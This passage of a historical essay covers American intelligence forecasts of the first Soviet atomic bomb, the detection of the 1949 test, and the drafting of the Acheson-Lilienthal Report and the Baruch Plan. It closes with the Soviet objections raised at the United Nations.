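American intelligence had evidence that the ore figures were wrong. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant had begun making 500 kilograms of distilled metallic calcium a day. By mid-January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium this pure is used to extract uranium metal from ore, and so much of it had no non-nuclear use. Later in 1947 the same source supplied papers for three rail cars bound for Elektrostal,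 a uranium works east of Moscow.

That much calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 CIA analysts took it as a sign that the Soviets were building two large reactors to make plutonium. Their estimate of Soviet ore was too low to support such a project, so they concluded that the project must be going badly. They could equally have concluded that the Soviets had more ore than estimated. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about.

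Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that analysts trained as physicists and engineers trusted a geological survey more than a spy, which seems a milder version of the same criticism. The surveys dated from before the war, when hardly anyone had looked for uranium because it had few uses beyond yellow pigment.

In the summer of 1948, the analysts raised their estimate of Soviet uranium but did not change their estimated date for the first Soviet bomb. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) instead increased the number of bombs the Soviets might have in 1955, to at most 20 if they finished the first in 1953 and at most 50 if they finished it in 1950.

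### The Soviet program

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, began recruiting senior colleagues in late 1942. He had very little uranium, according to The New York Review of Books. He could read intelligence from Britain but could not share it. He passed on stolen ideas by suggesting them in seminars as promising lines of research, according to a summary of Holloway's work by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Stalin and Beria knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency even on the eve of the Trinity test.

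That changed within two weeks of Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, the State Defense Committee's decree *On a Special Committee Under the GKO's Auspices* put Beria in charge of a committee that included Kurchatov. The committee was responsible for both the research and a geological search for uranium.

The ore went to factories such as Elektrostal, where Nikolaus Riehl, a German specialist in uranium metal, worked with a team from his old company. On 21 June 1946, two days after Gromyko presented his disarmament plan at the United Nations, the Soviet government set out the work of a new weapons laboratory. The USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) called for two bombs, the first a counterpart of the American plutonium bomb and the second a counterpart of the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. So designers were at work about two years before the Soviet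 Union could produce plutonium in quantity.

Kurchatov's team started a small experimental reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946. The CIA did not know this, but its analysts assumed in a report of 1 June 1947, as a worst case, that the Soviets had just reached this stage and would now match the American pace. The Americans had needed a little over 31 months from their first reactor, in December 1942, to the Trinity test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which they called "the absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

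The Soviets took 32 months to get from their first chain reaction to their first bomb test, about as long as the Americans had taken. American experience was therefore an excellent guide to this stage, although Steury argues that it offered no valid timeline for the Soviet program. The analysts were off by less than five months because they dated the start of the stage too late. Their larger mistake was to assume that the Soviets could hardly match the American pace. By the end of that year the CIA was advising that a Soviet bomb before 1953 was doubtful.

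The next step was a reactor large enough to make plutonium for weapons. It started up in June 1948 near Chelyabinsk, in the southern Urals, and used graphite to slow the neutrons, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. American intelligence was looking for reactors that used heavy water, which can do the same job. By July 1949 it had definite proof of a large program to make heavy water, and it calculated that reactors using only heavy water could not supply a bomb before mid-1951. The State Department acknowledged in its comments that no one could rule out graphite reactors, though there were no rumors of any.

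The analysts also had signs that the Soviets had finished a plant for extracting plutonium, so they kept mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. They were unsure whether the plant had anything to extract yet. It did, and eight weeks later the Soviets tested a plutonium bomb.

The Soviet government had been too optimistic about its own program. Holloway reports that the test came twenty months after the target it had set in 1946, which would put the target at the start of 1948. The CIA had received a report that the highest Soviet authority was seriously disturbed in the summer of 1947 by the lack of progress. Even with the delay, the test came years before the United States expected it.

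### What the spies and the Smyth Report saved

Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project supplied information that saved the Soviet Union a year or two, according to Burr (2009), who relies here on Holloway. The best known was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that historians had identified another, Oscar Seborer, who according to an associate handed over the "formula" for the bomb. The historians were still waiting for files that would show what his work had been.

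The year or two saved by espionage was substantial, but it accounts for only a quarter to a half of the CIA's error. By this estimate, the Soviets would have tested in 1950 or 1951 without espionage, still two to three years before mid-1953. They also needed ore and reactors, which stolen drawings could not replace. By late 1949 they had a working design and were waiting for plutonium to build a second bomb.

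The CIA's estimates made no allowance for espionage. Its analysts believed, at least until 1950, that the Soviets had gained no benefit from penetrating the Manhattan Project. They also thought a lack of good ore would cancel any advantage from spies or German scientists. Groves, who knew more than anyone about the penetration, seems not to have considered it in his forecasts either.

The Americans also published a good deal themselves. The Smyth Report, a technical and administrative history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth, appeared within days of the bombings. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes a meeting on 2 August 1945 at which officials argued over its release. Members of the British delegation resisted strongly, and Truman settled the matter only after both bombs had fallen. The report was valuable to a rival choosing among several expensive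 methods because it showed which ones the Americans had made to work. Steury lists it among the aids that the CIA's timeline ignored. It is hard to say how many months it saved, because Soviet scientists also had the spies' reports and could check one against the other.

### Finding the test

The United States might have missed the test. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting foreign atomic explosions, and an interim network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission had pressed for the network because he feared an "atomic Pearl Harbor", though few intelligence analysts expected it to detect anything soon.

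On 3 September 1949 a weather plane with special filters flew from Japan to Alaska, and technicians found radioactive traces on them when it landed. This was the detection network's 112th alert, and the first 111 all had natural causes, such as earthquakes. More flights followed, and the British sent up their own aircraft when the radioactive cloud approached Scotland. The Navy also found traces in rainwater it had been secretly collecting in Alaska and Washington.

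Burr's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* recounts that Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the head of the CIA, brought Truman the first report on 9 September. Its leading hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia. Laboratory analysis then showed that the debris came from a plutonium bomb and dated the explosion to the last days of August. On 20 September, when this work was nearly complete, the CIA's estimating office issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

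Three days later, Truman told the public that there was evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union, without explaining how he knew. The announcement probably stunned Stalin, who did not know that the Americans could detect a test. He had wanted to keep the test secret to avoid spurring them on. Even then, the Soviet government did not admit to a test, and tried to suggest that it had possessed the bomb since 1947.

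In October Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA's estimate had been off by "a few months". He was measuring from mid-1950, the date the agency had called remotely possible. Senator McMahon, the chairman, read out the date the agency had called most probable, which was almost four years off.

### A test, an arsenal and a way to deliver it

Stalin had no usable arsenal until at least two years after the first Soviet test in Kazakhstan, or about four years if the standard is production in quantity. Holloway dates the plutonium for the second bomb to 1 November 1949 and for the third to 28 December. Burr puts the Soviet arsenal at a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951, with production in quantity only from 1953.

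The CIA had made this distinction in its first forecast, in October 1946, when it expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953 and a stockpile by 1956. After the Soviet test, American officials were less careful. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviets could bomb the northwestern United States and return, using the Tu-4, their copy of the B-29, though targets further east would require one-way missions. Burr comments that this had little to do with the actual situation, since the Soviets had almost no atomic bombs.

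NSC-68, the policy paper that Truman's advisers completed in April 1950, after the first Soviet test, estimated that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950, 25 to 45 by mid-1951, 70 to 135 by mid-1953 and 200 by mid-1954. Less than two years earlier, the CIA had put the maximum at 50 bombs in 1955. The government had long underestimated the Soviet program and now overestimated it. At the end of 1951, six months after the date for which NSC-68 projected 25 to 45 bombs, the Soviet Union had only a handful.

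The third date was mid-1954, when the Soviets could do grave damage to the United States itself. NSC-68 estimated that 40 to 60 percent of Soviet bombs would reach their targets, so about 100 from a stock of 200 would hit the United States, which it judged enough to damage the country seriously. By the government's reckoning, the American homeland would not be in serious danger until nearly five years after the monopoly ended.

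The date that matters depends on what the leading country wants to do. If it wants to stop a rival from ever building a bomb, it has to act before the rival's first test, and preferably before the rival's reactors produce plutonium that could be hidden. If it is considering war, it can count on a somewhat longer period in which its own cities are fairly safe, although its allies' cities may not be. Britain, for example, was easier for Soviet bombers to reach than Chicago was.

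### What a correct forecast would have changed

On 25 April 1945, less than two weeks into Truman's presidency, Stimson (1945) told him in *Memorandum discussed with the President* that no other country could match the American position for some years, but that the United States would almost certainly not keep it indefinitely. That autumn, according to a paper in the State Department records, the scientists, industrialists and officers closest to the project gave Stimson a range of four to twenty years. This was wide enough to support almost any policy, and the paper took the upper end, reasoning that the monopoly would last no longer than twenty years. The lower end proved correct and would have made the case much more urgent.

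Truman seems to have held the longest estimate. Houghton reports that he thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement, and that after the Soviet test he wondered how "those Asiatics" had done it. Anyone with a correct forecast would first have had to overcome that belief.

An accurate estimate would have mattered most in deciding whether to wait. The American stockpile became large only in the last year of the monopoly. If Groves's forecast was right, a president could expect a decade or more with a large arsenal and no atomic rival, so it made sense to put off hard choices until the United States was in a stronger position. If Bush and Conant were right, the arsenal would become formidable at about the time the monopoly ended. Had Truman believed them, he would have known that waiting gained him very little.

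Knowing how long the lead would last would not have told Truman what to do. Bush and Conant took their short estimate as a reason to offer the Soviets a free exchange of scientific information, under an international body with access to every country's laboratories and plants. The same estimate could have been a reason to use force quickly. Stimson told Truman in September 1945 that whether the Russians needed four years or twenty to build a bomb mattered less than whether they would be willing partners once they had it.

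A better forecast would more clearly have helped the United States prepare. In reaction to the Soviet test, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and NSC-68 called for rapid rearmament in April. If his advisers had expected the test in 1949, they could have debated these questions in 1947 or 1948, before it frightened them.

The estimates' effect on the negotiations is more doubtful. The earliest date in the CIA's first estimate, issued in October 1946, was only four months after the actual Soviet test, so American officials had a tolerable forecast while the talks were still going on. Baruch pressed his plan to a vote that December anyway, knowing that the Soviets would not support it.

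## Drafting the offer: from the first proposals to the Baruch Plan

While some officials guessed at how long the monopoly would last, others drafted an offer to give it up. The first version, in 1944, was little more than one physicist's plea for openness. The version Baruch presented to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 included an international agency, fourteen numbered measures and a list of crimes. Over those two years the offer became much more precise and considerably more demanding of the Soviet Union.

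### From Bohr to the State Department

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the Americans and the British to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start talks on international control before the war ended. He put this to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. In his memorandum for Roosevelt, he asked for a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some guarantee of common security. As Zaidi and Dafoe note, he did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement, in what order the steps would come, or what would happen to existing plants. Neither leader took up his proposal. In their memorandum that September, Bush and Conant did name a mechanism, international inspection, though they would have kept manufacturing and military details secret.

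Stimson's memorandum to Truman of 11 September 1945 came closest to a plain bargain. The United States would stop improving and making bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same. It would lock up the bombs it had, and none of the three would use one unless all three consented. Stimson wanted Washington to take this directly to Moscow, with British backing, because he thought the Soviets would not take a proposal from a large group of nations seriously. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, quotes the historian Nic Lewis on Stimson's reasoning that atomic knowledge is a fact of nature and that trying to hide it would only encourage the Soviets to build their own bomb in secret. The memorandum included almost nothing on how the three countries would check on each other.

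Truman's cabinet split over the idea, and he decided to consult Britain and Canada first. On 15 November the three governments proposed a UN commission instead. According to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for Congress, they would share basic science with any country that did the same, but withhold practical knowledge until there were enforceable safeguards. Stimson's direct approach had been dropped within ten weeks. Summerscales reports that Oppenheimer later criticized the United States for relying on UN forums without real diplomatic power when it should have dealt with the Soviets at the highest level.

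That same month, Bush sent Byrnes the first proposal with definite stages. A UN agency would begin by spreading scientific information and giving scientists access to basic research in other countries. Inspection would follow, along with a gradual exchange of information on raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret know-how. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only after these steps. Byrnes had hoped to use the bomb as leverage but found that it did not help him, and he adopted a modified form of Bush's plan.

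Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, two State Department officials, turned Bush's draft into the official proposal that Byrnes took to Moscow in December. Their one important change was to let a later stage begin before an earlier one was complete. But the resolution that founded the UNAEC kept the three governments' November wording, which required each stage to succeed before the next began. Around the same time, according to Wu, Vandenberg and other members of Congress repeatedly made Truman promise not to release atomic information until safeguards were in place.

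### The case against inspection

In January 1946 the United States still had no detailed plan to put before the new commission. Byrnes asked Acheson's committee to study the controls and safeguards "necessary to protect this Government". Its other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. They gave the drafting to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power and development agency, chaired the group. The others were Oppenheimer, the telephone executive Chester Barnard, Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric.

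The consultants spent seven weeks on the problem and visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. At first they expected only to list alternatives, without recommending any. Like most people who had thought about the subject, they began with the idea of a treaty to outlaw the bomb and inspectors to enforce it. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, gives their unanimous conclusion that such a system offered no prospect of security.

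International control was difficult because peaceful and military nuclear programs use the same mines, plants and materials for most of the steps from ore to bomb. A power reactor also makes plutonium. If a treaty allowed reactors but banned bombs, inspectors would have to judge what a country intended to do with its plutonium, and the country could change its plans after they left.

Inspectors would also need to be everywhere, since no single checkpoint was reliable enough. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate of 300 inspectors for one gaseous diffusion plant. Besides reading meters and auditing accounts, inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants thought that having foreigners with special privileges pry into factories all over the country would be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others".

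They doubted that capable people would become inspectors. An agency that only policed would attract the kind of men who had joined the Prohibition squads, and it would soon fall behind the people it was watching, because inspectors cannot look for a process they have never heard of. Each country, suspecting that its neighbors were cheating, would also have a reason to start its own secret program.

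The difficulty of judging intent is a much more serious objection than the staffing problem, which looks manageable because three hundred inspectors is few beside the 125,000 people who had built the American plants. Conant and Groves still thought the consultants had gone too far. Conant considered it vital that inspectors could go where they liked. Lilienthal agreed to some changes, but Wu finds the tone of the final text still negative. McCloy wondered whether the plan might open up Russia's closed society. Acheson discouraged the idea, saying that a scheme for atomic energy could not settle the basic quarrel between the two countries.

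Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* traces the report's philosophy to Bush and Conant's 1944 memorandum. But Bush and Conant had relied mainly on inspection, while the consultants gave it a supporting role.

### Safe and dangerous activities

The consultants proposed forbidding countries to do the dangerous work, whatever their purpose, and giving it to an international agency. It is far easier to spot a forbidden operation than to tell whether a permitted one is being misused. If only the agency may mine uranium, any other mine breaks the rules, and nobody needs to find out what the ore is for. Barnard and colleagues call such a mine a "red light".

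This needed a line between what the agency would take over and what countries could keep. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved, or with small alterations could solve, one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing fissile material of sufficient quality and quantity, and turning that into a weapon. The dangerous list therefore had four parts:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium, a metal that can yield bomb material once a country has some uranium to start with
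- enriching uranium
- running reactors that make plutonium and plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives

The safe list included radioactive tracers for medicine and science, and research reactors too small to ever produce a dangerous amount of material. Power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts were less clearly safe. The consultants were willing to leave them to countries and companies under some supervision, provided they burned denatured fuel, which was hard to use in bombs, and contained no uranium or thorium from which to breed new fissile material. They estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one of these reactors would need two or three years to make a few bombs.

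A safe reactor needs fuel from a dangerous one. For each kilowatt from a safe reactor, the agency would have to generate about one kilowatt in making the fuel, so it would produce around half of the world's atomic power. Barnard and colleagues also expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move as the technology changed, and wanted the agency to keep redrawing it.

### Denaturing

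Most of the safe category depended on denaturing, which means adding a substance to fissile material that makes it unusable in bombs but still usable in reactors. The consultants believed that no known method could make an effective bomb from denatured uranium-235 or plutonium. A country could remove the denaturant, but it would need considerable skill and complicated plants, though not on the scale of Oak Ridge or Hanford.

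The natural choice of denaturant is another isotope of the same element, such as uranium-238 for uranium-235, because chemistry can hardly separate the two. This works fairly well with uranium, which will not explode if it contains enough uranium-238, so a country that wants a bomb has to enrich it again. Denaturing plutonium with plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons, makes a bomb more likely to go off too early and weakly, but does not prevent an explosion. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium.

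Zaidi and Dafoe describe denaturing as technically impossible, which is about right for plutonium but too strong for uranium. Twenty-five years after the negotiations, Wu wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated the principle in practice. Doubts began almost at once. Baruch thought denaturing had raised false hopes, and the UNAEC later accepted national plants running on denatured fuel only on the condition that the process proved feasible.

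Without denaturing, power reactors moved from the safe list towards the dangerous one, so the agency would have had to run or closely police nearly the whole industry. The consultants had rejected a complete international monopoly of that kind because it would cause resentment and the scheme might eventually lose support.

### What the Authority would own

Barnard and colleagues named their agency the Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, do all the mining, and run the refineries. It would own the enrichment plants and the large reactors, eventually including Oak Ridge and Hanford, and it alone could study atomic explosives. It would lease denatured fuel to countries for the safe uses but keep title to it, which would give its engineers a right to visit. The engineers could also offer technical advice, which the consultants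 hoped would make inspection less offensive and more effective.

If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the country to let the inspectors in. A government with something to hide could presumably refuse, but other governments would then have more reason to suspect it.

The Authority would have no significant army. For protection, it would instead spread its plants and stockpiles among countries in what the consultants called a strategic balance, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have similar plants on theirs. The consultants estimated that the government would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. Wu retells an example that one member of the group gave during the drafting, in which the ruler of Ruritania sends soldiers to throw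 out the Authority's staff. While he spends a year building a bomb, the other member countries wage conventional war against him, starting with an air attack on the plant.

Lilienthal admitted that the plan was essentially a warning system. Its value depended more on detecting hidden programs than on noticing seized plants. The consultants argued that the effort required, from mine to bomb, was too vast to conceal. American intelligence was failing to detect Soviet uranium mines at the time, and it later missed a large reactor. This weakens their argument, although the Authority's geologists and engineers would have had access that no American spy had. Uranium also turned out to be much more common than anyone had assumed, and Summerscales notes that by the 1950s owning the world's mines was no longer workable.

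The consultants asked fairly little of the United States at the start. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for the talks might save a capable rival as much as one of the five years it would otherwise need to build a bomb. American factories could keep making bombs even after the Authority opened. They would eventually have to stop, but Acheson's covering letter left the date to the American government.

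### Baruch's appointment

Byrnes published the report in March 1946 as a basis for discussion, not as policy. Its publication annoyed Baruch, who feared becoming a "messenger boy" for it. He fully accepted the job only after Truman and Byrnes convinced him that his own views would count.

Baruch brought his own people, including the bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt and a mining engineer, Fred Searls. He also invited Acheson's committee and the consultants to stay on, but they declined, partly because they wanted to be free to criticize him. Hancock thought that scientists were "unbending" and wrongly carried this habit into politics. The men who had worked out the plan would therefore not negotiate it, and they met only occasionally with those who would.

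Arguments over penalties took up much of that spring. The consultants had left penalties out of their proposals. The Department of Energy's history attributes this to a wish not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, while Wu also mentions their belief that technical advisers should not take a position on such a political question. When Baruch proposed penalties, Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues opposed him unanimously. They considered penalties unworkable in the political conditions of the time and told him that absolute security was impossible. Baruch went over their heads to Truman, who approved the penalties.

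### The plan, clause by clause

In the speech, which Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, opened by offering a choice "between the quick and the dead", the disputed terms come before the numbered ones. Baruch listed five offenses:

- possessing or using a bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material fit for one
- seizing the Authority's property or a plant it had licensed
- willfully interfering with its work
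- running a dangerous project without a license or in breach of one

The punishment was to be "immediate, swift, and sure", and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Baruch did not specify a punishment and left its severity to the nations that would sign the treaty, though he did suggest holding individuals responsible, as at the Nuremberg trials. Zaidi and Dafoe take the threat to include atomic attack, which is a fair inference about where it might lead, but Baruch did not mention such an attack in his speech.

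Baruch then said what the United States would do in return. Once a control system with penalties was in effective operation, it would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones as the treaty laid down, and see that the Authority had full information on producing atomic energy. The fourteen measures followed:

1. **General.** The Authority would control the field by owning, licensing, operating, inspecting and managing, with as little disturbance as possible to existing private, corporate and state arrangements.
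2. **Raw materials.** It would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its "dominion", in a form that could vary from one deposit to another.
3. **Production plants.** It would have complete managerial control wherever anyone made fissile material in dangerous quantities, and would own the product.
4. **Explosives.** It alone could do research on atomic explosives.
5. **Distribution.** It would spread its dangerous activities and its stockpiles around the world.
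6. **Non-dangerous activities.** Countries and their citizens could do other research, use tracers and research reactors and, to some extent, produce power, all under license. Baruch added that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safeguard.
7. **The dividing line.** The Authority would keep re-examining what counted as dangerous.
8. **Operation.** It would run, and not merely inspect, any uranium or thorium plant that had reached the potential for dangerous use.
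9. **Inspection.** Since only the Authority could lawfully do dangerous work, anyone else seen doing it would set off the alarm.
10. **Access.** All its qualified representatives would have the right to come and go.
11. **Staff.** It would recruit for competence and, as far as possible, internationally.
12. **Stages.** The charter would fix the stages, or a way of moving from one to the next.
13. **Disclosures.** The United States would immediately provide what others needed to understand the plan. More would follow after ratification, and the country would hand over control of its atomic activities as each stage required.
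14. **National authorities.** These would be subordinate to the Authority as far as its work required.

Most of the Baruch Plan comes from the report by Barnard and colleagues, in places almost word for word. The Department of Energy's history describes enforcement as the only major change. Zaidi and Dafoe identify others, including a shift of mining and refining towards private industry, and the plan's text supports them on mining.

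| Term | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of mines | The Authority owns or leases all useful deposits and does the mining and refining itself. | The Authority has "dominion" over raw materials. Existing owners can keep their mines under its control. |
| Punishment | None. A violation is a warning, and other countries decide what to do. | Swift and certain punishment for five listed offenses, with the penalties left to the treaty. |
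| Veto | No mention. The Security Council might oversee the Authority. | No veto to protect a violator. |
| End of the American bombs | At some unspecified stage. Production can continue after the Authority opens. | After the whole control system is working. Production then stops, and the treaty governs disposal. |

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan are closer on the last point than Baruch's reputation suggests. Neither set a date for the Americans to stop making bombs, and both let them continue while the Authority was being set up. Zaidi and Dafoe also object that Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet raw materials first, but the report had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job. The question of whether that order was fair therefore applies to both plans.

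The American delegation gave more detail on mines in a memorandum of July 1946, which Wu quotes. It proposed that the Authority own all uranium and thorium "produced", while mining remained in national hands under strict control. The Authority would own the ore once it left the ground.

### Why the offer changed

Any treaty had to get through the Senate, and Congress was unwilling to share secrets. A spy case in Canada early in 1946 had revealed that atomic information was reaching Moscow. Wu cites polls in which people were less likely to approve of international control if the question also mentioned "bomb secrets". Even Britain, a partner in the wartime project, could not get what it believed the Americans had promised. In April 1946 Truman told the British that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science, not help building plants.

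Meanwhile Congress was fighting over who should run atomic energy at home, and mainly over how much power to give the military. The supporters of civilian control won. But the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed that July, also banned the exchange of information on industrial uses with any foreign country until Congress itself declared that effective international safeguards existed, though a treaty could override the act's provisions. The act came six weeks after Baruch's speech, too late to shape the offer. The debate over it certainly did shape the offer, because anyone drafting terms in the spring of 1946 knew what kind of Congress would vote on them.

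This was also why Truman wanted Baruch, whom the public trusted. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once Baruch had stated in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without the consent of Congress. Truman gained a negotiator who could probably get a treaty through the Senate, but who had strong opinions and whose resignation would have been awkward.

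Baruch at first wanted to propose world disarmament covering every kind of weapon. Byrnes called this "a serious mistake", and a senator advised him to "stick to his knitting". Wu suggests that Baruch insisted on penalties partly to make up for losing the larger plan. This is a guess about his motives, but it fits the speech, in which he still called for the elimination of war.

The change on mines had a more ordinary cause. Mining executives sought Baruch out, and one warned him that international management would upset wages and cause endless trouble with staff of different nationalities. Hancock objected that the plan violated the rights of private enterprise, and that no country would give up mines important to its economy just because they yielded uranium as a by-product. He preferred more inspection and less ownership. Acheson replied that the Russians would never accept inspection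 as the main safeguard, and the two men did not settle the disagreement. Searls doubted that the Authority could manage all the sources of ore, for technical reasons, and later discoveries of uranium proved him largely right.

The influence of the armed forces is harder to determine. By April 1946 the Army had discharged nearly 7 million people, and by the end of June it had about 1.4 million left. Bush argued that if the United States gave up its bombs in a single step after such a demobilization, the Soviet Union's large armies would give it the advantage. This was a strong reason to keep the bombs until late in the process, and Truman agreed. In July he told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. However, Baruch's change on punishment did not come from the generals and admirals. Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted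 that penalties would be effective or acceptable, while General Carl Spaatz of the Army Air Forces favored them. Wu finds that none of these opinions affected the decision.

Fear of Soviet cheating affected the Baruch Plan. Baruch's circle assumed that any violator would probably be the Soviet Union or one of its allies, and had watched the Soviet Union use its veto repeatedly in the first months of the Security Council. They also had less confidence than the consultants in the warning that a violation would give. Baruch put the warning time at three months to a year, and expected technical progress to shorten it. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty and then vetoed any response, the United States would have given up its bombs for nothing.

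Baruch's demand for a no-veto rule reversed an American position. The United States had supported the veto during the drafting of the UN Charter, because its leaders would not let anyone order American forces into action without American consent. The rule applied to all five permanent members, including the United States.

### Enforcement, or terms meant to be refused

Baruch's defenders can say that he dealt with a question the consultants had avoided, which was whether other governments would act on the warning a treaty gave them. In the 1930s they had not. Hancock raised this in a memorandum on a talk with Oppenheimer at Baruch's home on 5 April 1946. He wrote that everyone had known what Germany and Japan were doing and nobody had prepared. He doubted that Americans would launch an atomic attack just "because some foreign nation gets off the reservation", and called this the crux of the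 issue.

His doubt shows that Baruch's team saw a real gap in the plan, but a clause against the veto does not fill it. Removing the veto would not make Americans willing to attack a violator, and if they were already willing, they could presumably act without the Security Council's permission. The clause made the plan look more certain than Baruch's own deputy believed it was.

Other historians believe that Baruch intended the Soviets to refuse. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock, who argues that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". They conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope of agreement it had and was negotiating for show. Lewis says that people at the time generally accepted that the Soviets would not agree to inspectors and penalties they could not veto. Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

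Baruch seems to have been writing mainly for the Senate and the American public, and to have cared much less about Soviet agreement, but none of this shows that he wanted to fail. He had fought first for general disarmament and then, against the advice of nearly everyone who understood the subject, for penalties, which would be odd if he had only wanted a quick Soviet refusal. Whatever his motives, a plan that could pass the Senate in 1946 had to promise certain punishment and late disarmament, and Stalin had little reason to accept either.

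The original report might not have done any better than Baruch's version, because the parts he left unchanged already required a great deal of the Soviets. Foreign geologists would have searched the Soviet Union for uranium, and a foreign agency would have owned and run its most secret factories while the Americans still had their bombs. However, Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, suggests that there might have been no Cold War if Acheson had succeeded, and Summerscales describes the Soviets as cautiously interested in the report before they rejected Baruch's version.

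## Negotiating the offer: the Soviet answer at the United Nations

When the UNAEC met on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech, most of the members who spoke were ready to work from the American plan. Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico supported it, according to a cable home from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), and Britain did not intend to put forward a plan of its own. Gromyko proposed instead that countries begin by banning the bomb.

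### The Gromyko plan

Gromyko's *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) was three pages long. Signatories would promise not to use, make or keep atomic weapons, and to destroy all existing stocks, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Zaidi and Dafoe add that violations would count as a crime against humanity, but that each country would set the penalties in its own law.

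Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reports that Gromyko defended this last term in July on the principle of sovereignty. Each nation would punish violators within its own borders. This was the weakest part of his plan, because the main danger was a government secretly building bombs, and such a government was unlikely to prosecute itself.

Gromyko also proposed two committees. One would organize the exchange of scientific information, including industrial methods and the location of raw materials. The other would prepare treaties like his own and study how to police production, organize control and punish violators. In June 1946, then, he left control for later and gave no details, but he did not reject it. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe think Moscow expected a refusal and made the proposal for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American program. The first committee's task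 fits that reading, since industrial methods were what Congress was least willing to share.

The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied that countries had tried simple bans before, and listed several that had failed, including one on poisoning wells. Gromyko had a better precedent in poison gas. He told the Security Council in February 1947 that if civilized nations could agree not to use gas or germs in war, they could surely do the same with atomic bombs. But by his own description, those agreements prohibited only use. A country that signed one could keep its gas in case an enemy cheated, whereas Gromyko wanted the United States to destroy its bombs.

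Gromyko was vaguer about the veto at first. Zaidi and Dafoe describe his plan as insisting that the veto apply to all atomic matters, but the Australians heard him stress unanimity without explicitly addressing the veto. But on 24 July he declared in a closed meeting that the Soviet Union would not accept the American plan, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021).

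### The Soviet objections

One Soviet complaint was that the United States would control the new agency, which would decide by majority vote. The voting at the United Nations supports this. The American plan won ten of the twelve votes in the UNAEC and later nine of the eleven in the Security Council, and each time the Soviet Union had a single ally. The Authority might well have hired impartial engineers, but somebody had to decide where to build the reactors and how much fissile material each should make, and the Soviets had good reason to expect to lose those votes.

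The Soviets also objected to foreign ownership of their industry. In the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), Gromyko protests that the agency would even have the right to own and manage atomic plants. In June 1948, Dmitry Manuilsky, who represented Soviet Ukraine, argued more broadly that the Americans wanted to control things, when the danger lay in what people did with them. He imagined Chicago deciding to stop the slaughter of cattle. The simple course would be to prohibit it and enforce the prohibition, but the butchers would demand that the city first take control of the ore used to make their knives.

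The comparison works for cattle and iron ore because a slaughterhouse is easy to find and iron ore has countless other uses. Uranium had very few other uses, and a government could hide a finished bomb much more easily than a mine or a reactor, which is why Barnard and colleagues had chosen ownership. Gromyko's point was stronger as a political objection. The Soviet state planned its whole economy, and foreign managers would have run a part of it that might one day supply much of the country's power. American mine owners had disliked the same idea, and Baruch had changed his plan to suit them.

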